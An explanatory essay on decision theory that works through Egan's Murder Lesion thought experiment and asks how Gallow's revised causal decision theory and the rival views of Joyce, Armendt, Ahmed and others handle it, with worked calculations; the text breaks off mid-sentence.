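# Gallow's revised causal decision theory and Egan's Murder Lesion case

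## The Murder Lesion case and the problem it poses

Decision theory studies what makes a choice rational when you are unsure of the facts. Its two main schools disagree about choices that are evidence of something they cannot affect. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), you should choose the act you would be most pleased to learn you had chosen. According to orthodox causal decision theory (orthodox CDT), you should choose the act with the highest expected value, calculated using your present probabilities for the facts your act cannot influence. Orthodox CDT is one version of causalism, the more general view that whether a choice is rational depends on what you can expect it to cause, not on what it merely indicates.

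The philosopher Andy Egan proposed Murder Lesion, a short story about a would-be killer, as a counterexample to orthodox causal decision theory (CDT). A draft of his paper dates from 2005, and the *Philosophical Review* published the paper in 2007. In 2020 J. Dmitri Gallow, himself a causalist, published a revision of CDT designed for choices with a similar structure. Gallow mentions Egan's paper only in a footnote and never works through Murder Lesion, so finding out how his theory handles the case takes a separate calculation, which requires describing the case in some detail.

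### Mary, Alfred and the lesion

Mary is wondering whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. If she hits him, her life gets much better. If she misses, it gets much worse, because Alfred always learns of failed attempts and reacts badly. If she leaves him alone, her life stays as it is, which is tolerable. Egan (2005), in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, says that Mary has been to the shooting range, her gun is well maintained, and Alfred is large and slow. She therefore thinks that if she were to shoot, she would very probably hit.

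But Mary also knows of a brain lesion that makes people more likely to attempt murder and spoils their aim. If she has it, her hand will almost certainly shake as she fires, despite her training. Most people who shoot have the lesion, so most of them miss.

The published text also stipulates that Mary is "fairly confident that she will not actually shoot" (quoted in Armendt 2019, *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*). The case depends on this stipulation, because Mary believes both that most shooters miss and that she would hit if she shot. She can hold both beliefs only because she doesn't expect to shoot. A footnote in Egan's draft claims that her probability of shooting must be below one half for her beliefs to be coherent, which is slightly too strong. Suppose she is 60% likely to shoot, and her chance of hitting if she shot is 0.45 supposing she does shoot and 0.9 supposing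 she doesn't. Her overall chance of hitting if she shot is then still 0.63. But the idea behind the footnote is right, since Mary must be less confident in her aim the more likely she thinks she is to shoot.

### Two measures of an act

A state of nature is a way things may be that your choice does not causally affect. For Mary the relevant states are having the lesion and lacking it. Write K for a state of nature, and D(AK) for how desirable it is to do act A in state K. EDT and orthodox CDT both score an act by averaging these desirabilities over the states. They differ in the probabilities they use as weights, as the definitions that Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, gives make plain:

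D(A) = Σ Pr(K | A) · D(AK)

U(A) = Σ Pr(K) · D(AK)

Each sum runs over all the states K. D(A), EDT's measure, weights each state by how likely it is given that you do A, so the weights can differ between acts. U(A), orthodox CDT's measure, weights each state by how likely you think it is now, so the weights are the same for every act. Egan uses the same two formulas, but his Ks are hypotheses about how the things you care about depend on what you do.

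Causalists prefer U because of Newcomb's Problem, which Gallow retells as a game show with two doors instead of the usual two boxes. Door 1 has either $1,000,000 or nothing behind it, and door 2 has a guaranteed $10,000. You may open door 1 alone or both doors, and you keep whatever you find. Before filming, the producers predicted your choice from your social media accounts. They put the million behind door 1 if they predicted that you would open only that door, and put nothing there if they predicted that you would open both. Whichever you choose, the probability that they predicted it correctly is 51%.

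For EDT the sums come out as follows:

D(one door) = 0.51 × 1,000,000 + 0.49 × 0 = 510,000

D(both doors) = 0.49 × 1,010,000 + 0.51 × 10,000 = 500,000

So by EDT you should open one door and leave $10,000 behind. Yet the million is already in place or absent, and in either case opening both doors gets you $10,000 more. Opening both therefore causally dominates opening one, meaning it leads to a better outcome in every state of nature. U also ranks opening both doors higher. If b is your probability that you will open both doors, then U(one door) is 510,000 − 20,000b and U(both doors) is 520,000 − 20,000b, so opening both is ahead by 10,000 whatever b is. Causalists call EDT's mistake here "managing the news", which means picking the act that would be a welcome sign of how things stand even though it leaves you poorer.

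Some evidentialists defend choosing the single door. Others, including Ellery Eells, argue that you would notice which way you were leaning before you chose, and that this "tickle" would already give you all the information about the prediction that your choice could. EDT would then favour both doors too. Gallow replies that such tickles will sometimes exist, but that you cannot always rely on them, because you may lack introspective access to your own probabilities and desires, not know how they will lead to a choice, or choose without deliberating at all.

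Egan's own case against EDT, Smoking Lesion, has the same structure. Susan knows that smoking is strongly correlated with lung cancer, but only because one underlying condition tends to cause both. She would rather smoke whether or not she gets cancer. Smoking is bad news for her, so D counts against it, but it does her no harm, and Egan thinks it obvious that she may as well smoke. Susan's condition puts her at risk of cancer whatever she does, and smoking is the better option whether or not she has the condition. Mary's lesion, by contrast, harms her only if she pulls the trigger, and whether she has it determines which option is better.

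### Joyce's numbers

Egan assigns 10 to a hit, −10 to a miss and 0 to refraining, but he puts only loose constraints on Mary's probabilities. Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, supplies a full set. In his retelling Alfred is a despot and the person with the gun is a citizen with no moral qualms about killing him, but the figures serve just as well for Mary. One person in five has the lesion. Of those who have it, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of those who lack it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. Out of every 100 people, then:

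| | Shoot | Refrain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No lesion | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Hitting Alfred is worth 10, missing him is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0 with or without the lesion. A gamble with a 75% chance of a hit and a 25% chance of a miss is therefore worth the same as not shooting.

Suppose Mary regards herself as a random member of this population. Her act probability for shooting (how likely she thinks it is that she will choose to shoot) starts at 24%, which fits Egan's stipulation that she is fairly confident she won't. Her probability of having the lesion starts at 20%. Of the 24 shooters 16 have the lesion, and of the 76 refrainers 4 do, so:

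Pr(lesion | shoot) = 16/24 = 2/3

Pr(lesion | refrain) = 4/76 = 1/19, or about 0.053

(Joyce prints the second figure as 0.055, a small slip that affects nothing.)

Orthodox CDT uses neither of these conditional probabilities directly. It uses Mary's present probability of having the lesion:

U(shoot) = −30 · Pr(lesion) + 10 · (1 − Pr(lesion)) = 10 − 40 · Pr(lesion)

With Pr(lesion) at 0.2, this comes to 2. Refraining is worth 0, so by orthodox CDT Mary should shoot. EDT replaces Pr(lesion) with the conditional probability of 2/3, which gives D(shoot) = 10 − 40 × 2/3, or about −16.7. This is less than the 0 for refraining, so by EDT she should not shoot.

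### Why the advice does not hold still

The figure of 2 depends on Mary's expecting not to shoot. Call her probability of shooting s. Her probability of having the lesion is then an average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely she is to do each thing:

Pr(lesion) = (2/3) · s + (1/19) · (1 − s)

Putting this into the formula for U(shoot) gives roughly 7.9 − 24.6s. Shooting and refraining have equal utility when Pr(lesion) is exactly 1/4, which happens when s = 9/28, or about 0.32. Orthodox CDT favours shooting below that point and refraining above it. Mary starts only slightly below it, at 0.24. If she comes to think she is 50% likely to shoot, the utility of shooting falls to about −4.4. If she becomes certain that she will shoot, it falls to −16.7, the value EDT assigned to shooting from the start.

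Suppose Mary tries to follow orthodox CDT. She calculates that shooting is the better act and begins to settle on it. But her growing resolve is evidence that she has the lesion, and once s passes 9/28, refraining becomes the better act. Turning towards refraining then gives her evidence that her aim is good. As s falls towards zero, the utility of shooting rises to about 7.9, and shooting is again the better act. Neither of her options is ratifiable, where an act is ratifiable if it still looks at least as good as every alternative on the supposition that you choose it.

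As Joyce points out, the structure of the case is older than Egan's paper. It is a lopsided version of Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1978. A man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death will be waiting in whichever city he was reliably predicted to choose. As soon as he settles on one city, he has reason to wish he were going to the other. Gallow is bothered by how predictable such reversals are. The man knows before he decides what his decision will reveal, and Gallow thinks a theory of rational choice should take this information into account before recommending anything. Mary likewise knows all along that a decision to shoot would be a sign of the lesion.

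Newcomb's Problem produces no such reversal, even though the utilities there also vary with your act probabilities. As you become surer that you will open both doors, the utilities of both options fall, but their order never changes. In Murder Lesion, the utility of refraining stays at 0, while the utility of shooting falls from above 0 to below it as Mary becomes surer that she will shoot. The large penalty for missing makes this possible. Joyce considers a variant in which a failed attempt leaves Alfred slightly chastened, so that a miss is worth 1 instead of −30. Shooting is then better than refraining with or without the lesion, so it no longer matters how likely Mary thinks she is to shoot.

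### Egan's argument

Egan's case against orthodox CDT comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. If a theory of rational decision is correct, it never favours an irrational act.
2. Orthodox CDT favours shooting.
3. It is irrational for Mary to shoot.
4. So orthodox CDT is not the correct theory of rational decision.

The argument is valid, and it has the same form as the one from Smoking Lesion that led Egan to give up EDT. Few people would dispute the first premise. The second is true of Mary as Egan describes her, but on Joyce's figures it holds only while her probability of shooting is below 9/28. Joyce attacks this premise, arguing that orthodox CDT, properly applied, does not permit Mary to act on beliefs that ignore the evidence from her own inclinations.

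Egan relies mostly on intuition for the third premise. He asks readers to set their theories aside, imagine themselves in Mary's place and consider whether they would shoot. He concedes that some people have no clear intuition about Mary, and offers them a second case, the Psychopath Button. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would much prefer a world without them, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would far rather live among psychopaths than die. Egan reports that nearly everyone thinks Paul should not press the button, and he needs only one successful counterexample.

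Egan also offers a supporting principle that, faced with two options, it is irrational to choose the one you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome. He allows an exception when an unlikely prize is big enough, but on Joyce's figures the exception does not cover Mary. A miss has a probability of two in three and a value of −30, so a hit would have to be worth more than 60 to justify shooting, and it is worth only 10.

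More awkwardly, Egan's principle implies that refraining is irrational too. If Mary refrains, she should be about 95% confident that she lacks the lesion, and so that shooting would have gone well. She then confidently expects refraining to cause the worse outcome. So the principle cannot explain why shooting strikes people as a mistake and refraining doesn't. If the intuition about Mary is sound, there must be some difference between the two acts that the principle does not capture.

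Egan had no replacement for orthodox CDT and said that he wished he had. Under EDT, Mary would refrain from shooting, but the contestant in Newcomb's Problem would leave $10,000 behind door 2. Orthodox CDT also has no obvious part to discard because, as Egan observes, the feature that causes the trouble is the one that made the theory attractive. The theory uses the same probabilities for every act, which stops Susan from treating her cigarette as a reason for alarm but also stops Mary from taking account of what pulling the trigger would reveal about her aim. A causalist who wants to keep both intuitions needs a rule by which Mary refrains and the contestant still opens both doors. Gallow proposes counting what a choice reveals about how much good it would do and ignoring what it reveals about how good things already are.

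## How Gallow's theory decides whether to shoot

Opening only one door in Newcomb's Problem is a sign that the million is there, and shooting is a sign that Mary has the lesion. Neither act affects what it is a sign of. But which of Mary's options is better depends on whether she has the lesion, while the contestant's better option is the same whether or not the million is there.

Gallow distinguishes two kinds of news that choosing an act can give you. The first is about "the provisions of nature", his term for what is good or bad independently of your choice. The second is improvement news, which is about how much better or worse the act makes things than the alternative would. Gallow thinks you should ignore the first and count the second, and he calls his theory managing the improvement news (MIN). In his view, EDT goes wrong by counting both kinds of news, and orthodox CDT by counting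 neither.

### Using the news in advance

Gallow uses a lopsided version of Death in Damascus, in which Death tends to guess Damascus, to argue for counting improvement news. If you go to Damascus, there is a 90% chance that Death is waiting there. If you go to Aleppo, the chance that he is waiting there is only 60%. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. According to orthodox CDT, you should go to Aleppo if you think the chance that you will go there is below 80%, and to Damascus if you think it is above 80%. So by this rule, if you have nearly decided on Aleppo, you should switch to Damascus, where Death is much better at catching you, and once you have switched, you should switch back.

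As in the original case, the traveller could have foreseen these reversals. Gallow argues that if you can already know what you would learn by deciding on an act, you can take it into account before deciding.

The traveller can work out the improvement news for each act by supposing that he chooses it. If he supposes that he goes to Aleppo, then Aleppo is worth 4 and Damascus 6, so Aleppo's improvement news is 4 − 6 = −2. If he supposes that he goes to Damascus, then Damascus is worth 1 and Aleppo 9, so Damascus's improvement news is 1 − 9 = −8. The news about Aleppo is less bad, so he should go there, however likely he thought he was to do so.

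This argument alone does not establish MIN, because EDT uses the same foreseeable information and also favours Aleppo, where the traveller can expect 4 instead of 1. At most, the argument shows that the calculation should use probabilities conditional on the act. MIN also requires that these probabilities be used to calculate a difference between the two acts, and Gallow relies on Newcomb's Problem to support that claim.

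His definitions start from the utility that you would assign to B if you learned that you had chosen A:

U_A(B) = Σ Pr(K | A) · D(BK)

The improvement news of A, compared with B, is the difference between the two acts on the supposition that you choose A:

I_A(A,B) = U_A(A) − U_A(B)

The theory then compares the news from the two acts:

N(A,B) = I_A(A,B) − I_B(B,A)

If N(A,B) is positive, you should prefer A. If it is negative, you should prefer B, and if it is zero, you should be indifferent. (Choices among three or more acts need extra machinery.)

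In Newcomb's Problem, the improvement news is +10,000 for opening both doors and −10,000 for opening one, which gives N(both, one) = 20,000. The million does not affect this figure because it adds the same amount to both acts, so the contestant takes the extra money, as causalists think she should.

According to Gallow's *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, David Barnett and Abelard Podgorski also accept this rule for choices between two acts. Podgorski's *Tournament Decision Theory* (2022) explains it in terms of regret: if you will regret whichever act you choose, you should choose the one you will regret less. Ralph Wedgwood had earlier proposed an equivalent rule in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, in response to Egan. He scores each act against a benchmark in each state of nature, then averages the scores using probabilities conditional on the act. If the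 benchmark is midway between the values of the two acts, each score is half of Gallow's improvement news. For Egan's Psychopath Button, Wedgwood gets −50 for pressing and −5 for not pressing, so Paul should not press the button.

### Mary's two pieces of bad news

Gallow's paper does not discuss Murder Lesion, so the calculations below apply his formulas to it. Joyce assigns a value of 10 to a hit, −30 to a miss and 0 to refraining. He puts Mary's probability of having the lesion at 2/3 if she shoots and 1/19 if she refrains.

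I_shoot(shoot, refrain) = (10 − 40 × 2/3) − 0 ≈ −16.7

I_refrain(refrain, shoot) = 0 − (10 − 40 × 1/19) ≈ −7.9

N(refrain, shoot) ≈ −7.9 + 16.7 = 8.8

Mary should refrain, according to MIN. Her decision is self-frustrating, meaning that choosing either act is evidence that the other would have done more good. But if she shoots, she should expect to be 16.7 worse off than if she had refrained, whereas if she refrains, she should expect to be only 7.9 worse off than if she had shot.

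Egan's principle about confidently expected bad outcomes rules out both acts, so it cannot decide between them. MIN compares the size of the expected shortfalls and favours refraining, even though Mary should be more confident that refraining is a mistake. If she refrains, she is about 95% sure that shooting would have been better, whereas if she shoots, she is only two-thirds sure that refraining would have been better. But mistakenly shooting would leave her 30 worse off, while mistakenly refraining would leave her only 10 worse off.

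The verdict depends on the numbers. Let g be the gain from a hit and b the loss from a miss, and keep the assumption that people with the lesion always miss and people without it always hit. Write p for Pr(lesion | shoot) and q for Pr(lesion | refrain). Then:

I_shoot(shoot, refrain) = g − (g + b)p

I_refrain(refrain, shoot) = −g + (g + b)q

N(shoot, refrain) = 2g − (g + b)(p + q)

The last line is positive, and Mary should shoot, only if

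(p + q)/2 < g/(g + b)

She should shoot only if the average of her two conditional probabilities of having the lesion is less than the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. On Joyce's figures, the average is about 0.36 and the ratio is 0.25, so she should refrain.

The answer can be different with Egan's own payoffs, which are 10 for a hit and −10 for a miss. These raise the ratio to 0.5. If Joyce's probabilities stay the same, the average of 0.36 is below the ratio, so Mary should shoot according to MIN. The improvement news is about −3.3 for shooting and −8.9 for refraining. EDT still favours refraining, because two in three shooters miss.

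With Egan's payoffs, MIN favours refraining only if p and q add up to more than 1. That means Mary must be more confident that she has the lesion, supposing she shoots, than that she lacks it, supposing she refrains. Podgorski cites Murder Lesion as an especially forceful case against orthodox CDT and says the two-act rule gives the intuitive answer in such cases, but whether it does so here depends on details that Egan left open.

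### Why Mary's confidence drops out

Orthodox CDT favours shooting only while Mary thinks she probably won't shoot. MIN is a stable theory, one whose verdicts do not change with your act probabilities, and with two acts there is a simple way to see why. The utility of an act is an average of its utilities conditional on each choice, weighted by how likely you think each choice is. So if a is your probability of choosing A:

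U(A) − U(B) = a · I_A(A,B) − (1 − a) · I_B(B,A)

When a is one half, the right-hand side is half of N(A,B). So when there are only two acts, MIN always agrees with orthodox CDT as applied by someone who has the same conditional probabilities but thinks she is equally likely to choose either act. Mary's utility for shooting is roughly 7.9 − 24.6s, which is about −4.4 when s is one half. Doubling that gives −8.8, the margin by which shooting loses.

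By the same equivalence, MIN favours whichever option orthodox CDT favours when both are equally likely. Orthodox CDT is indifferent between Mary's options when she is 32% likely to shoot and favours refraining above that point, including at 50%, so MIN favours refraining too. In Gallow's Death in Damascus, orthodox CDT favours Aleppo whenever the chance of going there is below 80%, so MIN favours Aleppo.

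MIN gives equal weight to how things look supposing Mary shoots and how they look supposing she refrains. The one half is this weight, and it stays the same however sure she is that she won't shoot. Podgorski defends the equal weighting by arguing that, while you are still deliberating, you have no more reason to rely on one perspective than the other.

Gallow supports the same conclusion with a pleasant version of Death in Damascus. Your fairy godmother has left cake in whichever city she predicted you would visit, with the same percentages as before. Both acts now bring good improvement news, +2 for Aleppo and +8 for Damascus, so by MIN you should go to Damascus. By orthodox CDT, you must go to Aleppo if you start out more than 80% confident that you will. But you could form the intention to go to Damascus, which would lower your confidence that you will go to Aleppo and make going to Damascus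 rational. Gallow sees nothing irrational in forming that intention, and so nothing irrational in forming it and then acting on it.

This is a good reason not to rely on Mary's starting probabilities at all. It is a weaker reason for using equal weights in particular, since EDT also ignores her starting probabilities but doesn't average in this way. Raising the prize for a hit shows how much depends on the equal weights.

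### Raising the prize

Suppose the gain from a hit rises from 10, while Joyce's probabilities and the loss of 30 for a miss stay the same. Mary should then shoot under MIN once the gain passes 1230/73, or about 16.8. Under EDT, she should refrain until the gain reaches 60, because a shooter has only one chance in three of hitting.

In *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism* (2019), Jack Spencer thinks that Newcomb's Problem refutes EDT and is willing to let unstable cases refute orthodox CDT. In Gallow's rough statement of Spencer's rule for two acts, you must choose an act if it looks better now and would still look better supposing you chose it. The contestant therefore opens both doors. In a self-frustrating decision, you should instead compare U_A(A) with U_B(B), which are how well off you would expect to be supposing you chose each act. These are EDT's values, so the rule agrees with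 EDT in such decisions.

Mary's decision is self-frustrating for any gain between about 1.7 and 60, so by this rule she should refrain until the gain reaches 60. V-ratificationism, an older theory that Spencer discusses, has the same result. It ranks ratifiable acts above unratifiable ones, and if no act is ratifiable, it ranks the acts by EDT's measure.

| Theory | Mary should shoot if a hit is worth more than |
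|---|---|
| Orthodox CDT, with Mary 24% likely to shoot | 7.5 |
| MIN | about 16.8 |
| Spencer's rule, as Gallow roughly states it | 60 |
| EDT | 60 |

Suppose that a hit is worth 30. The improvement news is then −10 for shooting and about −26.8 for refraining, so Mary should shoot according to MIN. But she is still two-thirds likely to miss if she shoots, and a miss is as bad as a hit is good, so if she shoots, she should expect that shooting made things worse. If shooting looks foolish in Egan's story because she would probably miss and suffer for it, it should look foolish here too. MIN gives the intuitive answer when a hit is worth 10, but apparently not for the reason that people find it intuitive.

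A defender of MIN can reply that refraining looks even worse by the same test. Someone who refrains is 95% sure that she could have hit Alfred and been 30 better off. Passing up that chance may feel like less of a mistake than firing and missing, because she ends up where she started. But a theory that compares outcomes gives a forgone gain of 30 the same weight as a loss of 30.

The rules that favour refraining can also switch to shooting because of a harm that Mary's choice doesn't affect, which should bother a causalist. Suppose people without the lesion get migraines that make their outcome worse by 20 whether or not they shoot. The migraines make both of Mary's acts worse by the same amount, so the improvement news is still −10 for shooting and −26.8 for refraining. But EDT's value for refraining drops from 0 to about −18.9, since refrainers nearly all lack the lesion, while its value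 for shooting drops only from −10 to about −16.7. EDT now favours shooting, and so does Spencer's rule, because the decision is still self-frustrating and the rule compares the same two values. Mary would be shooting because it is a sign that she doesn't have migraines, which is managing the news in the way causalists object to in Newcomb's Problem.

So a causalist cannot defend refraining at a gain of 30 just by adopting one of these rules. MIN's advice is still uncomfortable, though, and becomes more so as the evidence gets stronger. Suppose that everyone who shoots has the lesion and nobody who refrains does. Then p is 1 and q is 0, their average is one half, and MIN tells Mary to shoot whenever a hit would gain more than a miss would lose. With a gain of 40 and a loss of 30, she should shoot even though she is certain that she will miss if she shoots. Everyone who takes this advice ends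 up at −30, while everyone who refrains ends up at 0.

Critics often object that causalists' advice leaves people poorer. In Newcomb's Problem, causalists can answer that someone who opened both doors and found no million could not have done better, because the million was never there. Mary cannot give this answer, because she would have avoided the loss by refraining. A defender of MIN has to say that someone who refrains also passes up something better, and that what she passes up is worth more. That is true, but it will persuade only people who already accept that the size of the shortfall is what matters.

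Wedgwood tests the rule on an example that, unlike Murder Lesion, has no option of doing nothing. You must take either the Left box or the Right box. If a predictor you trust completely expected you to take Left, there is $100 in Left and $120 in Right. If she expected you to take Right, there is $1,000 in Left and $500 in Right. So if you take Left, you expect to get $100, which is $20 less than is in Right. If you take Right, you expect to get $500, which is $500 less than is in Left. The two-act rule favours Left, while EDT and Spencer's rule favour Right. Wedgwood finds Left acceptable and thinks taking Right would be managing the news, but he reports that many of the philosophers he asked disagree.

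Their reaction cannot come from a reluctance to shoot or a preference for leaving things alone. But it could come from the attraction of the $500, which is on offer only because the predictor was more generous to people she expected to take Right. Mary's refusal to shoot is harder to explain away like this, because refraining is worth 0 to her with or without the lesion. Someone who would still refrain at a gain of 30 may just be asking whether shooting would leave her worse off than not shooting. To turn that question into a rule, a causalist would have to treat refraining as the default and explain why a loss from departing from the default matters more than a larger gain missed by keeping to it.

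## Whether the case shows that causal decision theory needs revising

Egan's argument for giving up orthodox CDT depends on the claims that the theory favours shooting and that shooting is irrational. Causalists who want to keep the theory as it is have disputed both.

### Deliberating to a standstill

Joyce attacks the first claim. He agrees that Mary should evaluate her acts using her present probabilities, but he thinks she may act on the result only once those probabilities include all the relevant evidence freely available to her. If she notices that she is leaning towards shooting, she has learned something about the lesion, so she should not simply act on the 20% she started with.

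Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, describes this kind of deliberation as a loop. You work out which act has the higher expected value, become more confident that you will choose it, adjust your probabilities for the states of nature to match, and repeat until nothing changes. On Joyce's figures, Mary's deliberation might go like this:

| Probability of shooting | Pr(lesion) | Value of shooting |
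|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | −1.9 |
| 0.32 | 0.25 | 0 |

At 0.40 Mary has gone too far, so she leans back. The size of each step is arbitrary, but the resting point is fixed at 9/28, where both acts are worth 0 and she has no reason to lean either way. Orthodox CDT then permits either act, and she just has to pick one.

On MIN, by contrast, Mary should strictly prefer refraining, because she should expect to lose 16.7 if she shoots and only 7.9 if she refrains. At the resting point of Joyce's deliberation, the expected loss from shooting times Mary's probability of shooting equals the expected loss from refraining times her probability of refraining, so the act with the larger expected loss has the lower probability. In any self-frustrating choice between two acts, the act to prefer on MIN is therefore whichever one Joyce's deliberator ends up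 more likely to choose. With Egan's payoffs of 10 and −10, Mary comes to rest about 73% likely to shoot, and on MIN she should shoot. Gallow treats the difference between the two losses as a reason to prefer one act, whereas for Joyce it affects only how confident Mary is about what she will do when the acts tie.

Arif Ahmed finds this resting state puzzling, because it is odd to be confident that you will do one thing while being indifferent between it and the alternative. Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, replies that an animal between two equally good stacks of hay could resolve to eat from one, and would then be confident that it would do so. That is true, but the stacks stay equally good after the animal has resolved. If Mary resolves to shoot, she gains new evidence that she has the lesion, which makes shooting worse than refraining and so no longer permissible.

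It also extends to cases where shooting looks plainly foolish. Suppose a hit would gain Mary only 2, with everything else the same. If she shoots, she should expect to be about 19.3 worse off than if she had refrained. If she refrains, she should expect to be only 0.3 worse off than if she had shot. The decision is still self-frustrating, so Joyce's account still ends in a tie and permits either act. Joyce can point out that Mary would come to rest only about 1.6% likely to shoot, but his account, unlike MIN, does not imply that shooting would be a mistake.

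Joyce's reply also works only if Mary can tell which way she is leaning. Gallow answered Eells that people sometimes can't, or that they choose without deliberating. If Mary is like that, the evidence about her leanings isn't freely available, so Joyce's condition doesn't require her to consider it, and according to orthodox CDT she should shoot, given her starting beliefs. Schwarz thinks one can perhaps imagine such an agent, but that real people are not like that. Yet causalists usually object that the tickle defence of EDT assumes too much self-knowledge, so they can't comfortably assume the same self-knowledge here. To apply MIN, Mary needs only the probability of the lesion conditional on each act, which she can know without observing her own leanings.

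### Comparing acts from different states of belief

Joyce also objects that EDT uses different beliefs to evaluate shooting and refraining, since it evaluates each act as if Mary had learned that she would do it. Joyce thinks Mary should compare both acts using the same beliefs, the ones she has when she chooses.

Joyce wrote before Gallow published MIN, so applying the objection to MIN goes beyond what he says. The objection applies only in part. Each piece of improvement news comes from comparing the two acts within a single state of belief, which EDT never does. But MIN then has Mary compare the −16.7 from one state with the −7.9 from the other, and Joyce could ask what justifies that comparison.

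MIN gives the verdict that orthodox CDT would give if Mary thought both acts equally likely. A defender of MIN might therefore argue that the verdict does rest on a single state of belief, but Mary's evidence doesn't support that state. Her credence that she will shoot starts at 24% and settles at 32%.

Gallow's argument from foreseeable news is a better reply. Mary already knows how large a loss she would expect after each choice, so she can compare the two losses now without being in either state of belief. This shows that the comparison makes sense, but not that the two losses should count equally. Joyce could still say that Mary should weight them by how likely she is to make each choice, as orthodox CDT does.

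### Armendt's Simple Response

Armendt defends orthodox CDT without requiring Mary to reach a resting point. According to what he calls the Simple Response, what CDT recommends at any moment depends on what she believes at that moment. It recommends shooting given her initial beliefs, and refraining once she thinks she probably has the lesion. Armendt thinks both recommendations are right when given, and that Egan mistakenly holds CDT to the first after Mary's beliefs have changed.

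Armendt also uses this to explain Egan's intuition. Readers imagine Mary deciding to shoot, realise that she probably has the lesion, and conclude that she should refrain. They stop after one step of the deliberation. If they took another, they would notice that someone who refrains probably lacks the lesion, which makes shooting look better again. Armendt sees no reason to stop after the first step, so he doubts the intuition shows that refraining is the only rational choice.

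Joyce and Armendt mostly agree about the case where Mary has unlimited time and deliberation takes no effort, but they differ about the case where she has to act sooner. Deliberation usually takes time and effort, and Armendt thinks that if Mary runs out of time, she should do whatever her current beliefs favour, even if she has not reached a resting point. That point can be hard to find when the payoffs and probabilities are uneven, so he also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that anyone who recognises this kind of problem should just pick an option.

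Armendt answers the complaint that the theory's advice keeps changing by saying that it changes in light of new information. Gallow's point, however, is that Mary could have foreseen this information. Armendt can fairly reply that Mary doesn't yet know whether she will shoot, and that her present credence of 20% already averages over both possibilities. But then what Mary should rationally do depends on when she happens to stop deliberating. If she has to act at once, she should shoot, and if she has just begun to favour shooting strongly, she should refrain, although she knew the same facts about the lesion all along.

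Bales (2018), in *Intentions and instability*, argues that Egan's objection fails if decision theory evaluates intentions instead of acts. But an intention to shoot is also a sign of the lesion, so Gallow's question about foreseeable news comes up again when Mary decides which intention to form.

### Ahmed's argument and the second gun

Ahmed has tried to show that causalists have to accept shooting. In *Smokers and psychos* (2010), he argues that if Newcomb's Problem doesn't refute orthodox CDT, Egan's cases don't either. In *Push the Button* (2012), he adds that anyone who shares Egan's intuition must have circular preferences in another case, and he considers such preferences untenable. His example is the Psychopath Button, but Noonan, in *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option*, says the same reasoning covers Murder Lesion.

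In an adapted version, Mary has a second gun. Using it reduces her payoff by 1, and choosing it is no evidence about whether she has the lesion, though the lesion would spoil her aim with either gun.

| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Usual gun | −30 | 10 |
| Second gun | −31 | 9 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

First suppose Mary can only use the second gun or refrain. Her probability of having the lesion is 20% either way, so using the gun is worth 9 − 40 × 0.2 = 1, and she should shoot according to both EDT and orthodox CDT. Next suppose she has to use one of the guns. The usual gun is better by 1 whether or not she has the lesion, so this is a version of Newcomb's Problem, and a causalist will choose the usual gun even though choosing it is a bad sign. Finally, suppose all three options are open. If the usual gun is better than the second and the second is better than refraining, then the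 usual gun is better than refraining. Taking away the second gun, which she wasn't going to use, shouldn't change that. So Mary should shoot in the original case.

Noonan accepts Ahmed's reasoning but not his conclusion. He agrees with Egan that the act in question is irrational, and infers that the contestant in Newcomb's Problem should take only one box (or open only one door, in Gallow's version). Yet he also says that the only reason for taking both boxes is that doing so gets you more than taking one would, whatever the predictor did, and he points out that this reason is missing from Egan's cases. A causalist could treat the cases differently for that reason, but would still have to say where Ahmed's argument goes wrong.

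Schwarz replies that the argument wrongly assumes that an act has the same value whatever the alternatives are. If Mary has to choose between the two guns, she should expect to take the usual one and so think she probably has the lesion, which makes using that gun worth about −16.7. If she has to choose between the usual gun and refraining, her deliberation settles at a point where using the gun is worth 0. Her beliefs about what she will do and about whether she has the lesion both depend on her options. Preferring one gun in the first choice therefore doesn't commit her to shooting in the second.

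This answer doesn't work for MIN, because MIN's verdicts don't depend on what Mary expects to do. Suppose all three options are open, and the probability of the lesion is 2/3 if she takes the usual gun, 1/5 if she takes the second and 1/19 if she refrains. In pairwise comparisons, MIN ranks the usual gun above the second by 2, the second gun above refraining by about 7.9, and refraining above the usual gun by about 8.8. This is the circle Ahmed warned about, and without a further rule, MIN leaves Mary with no best act. So Ahmed's argument is a bigger problem for Gallow's revision than for orthodox CDT, provided Mary can deliberate in the way Joyce and Schwarz describe.

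### Framing and risk

The other way to defend orthodox CDT is to question whether shooting is irrational. Joyce suspects that people see refraining as the safe option and overweight the possible loss from shooting. He reframes the case so that refraining lets ten people die. If each life counts as one unit and the gaps between the outcomes stay the same, nobody dies if the shot hits, and forty people die if it misses. The decision has the same structure, but refraining no longer feels like leaving things alone. Anyone who changes their mind on hearing this version was responding to the description, since orthodox CDT, EDT and MIN all treat the two versions alike. Armendt allows that framing may play a part, but he thinks Egan's story draws attention to what Mary comes to expect more than to how much she dreads missing.

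Solomon suggests that the intuition comes from risk aversion. He focuses on the Frustrater, a case by Spencer and Ian Wells in which you can take one of two boxes or an envelope that certainly contains $40. The boxes contain $100 between them, but a reliable predictor has tried to keep the money out of the box you will take. On orthodox CDT, at least one of the boxes always has an expected value of $50 or more, so the envelope is never the best choice. Solomon shows that a causalist who dislikes risk can prefer the envelope.

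He uses a theory by Lara Buchak, which for two outcomes takes the value of the worse one and adds the gap between them multiplied by r(p). Here p is the probability of getting the better outcome, and r is a function that represents your attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. Solomon uses r(p) = p², which gives less weight to uncertain gains. He doesn't discuss Murder Lesion, but on Mary's starting beliefs she has an 80% chance of hitting, so:

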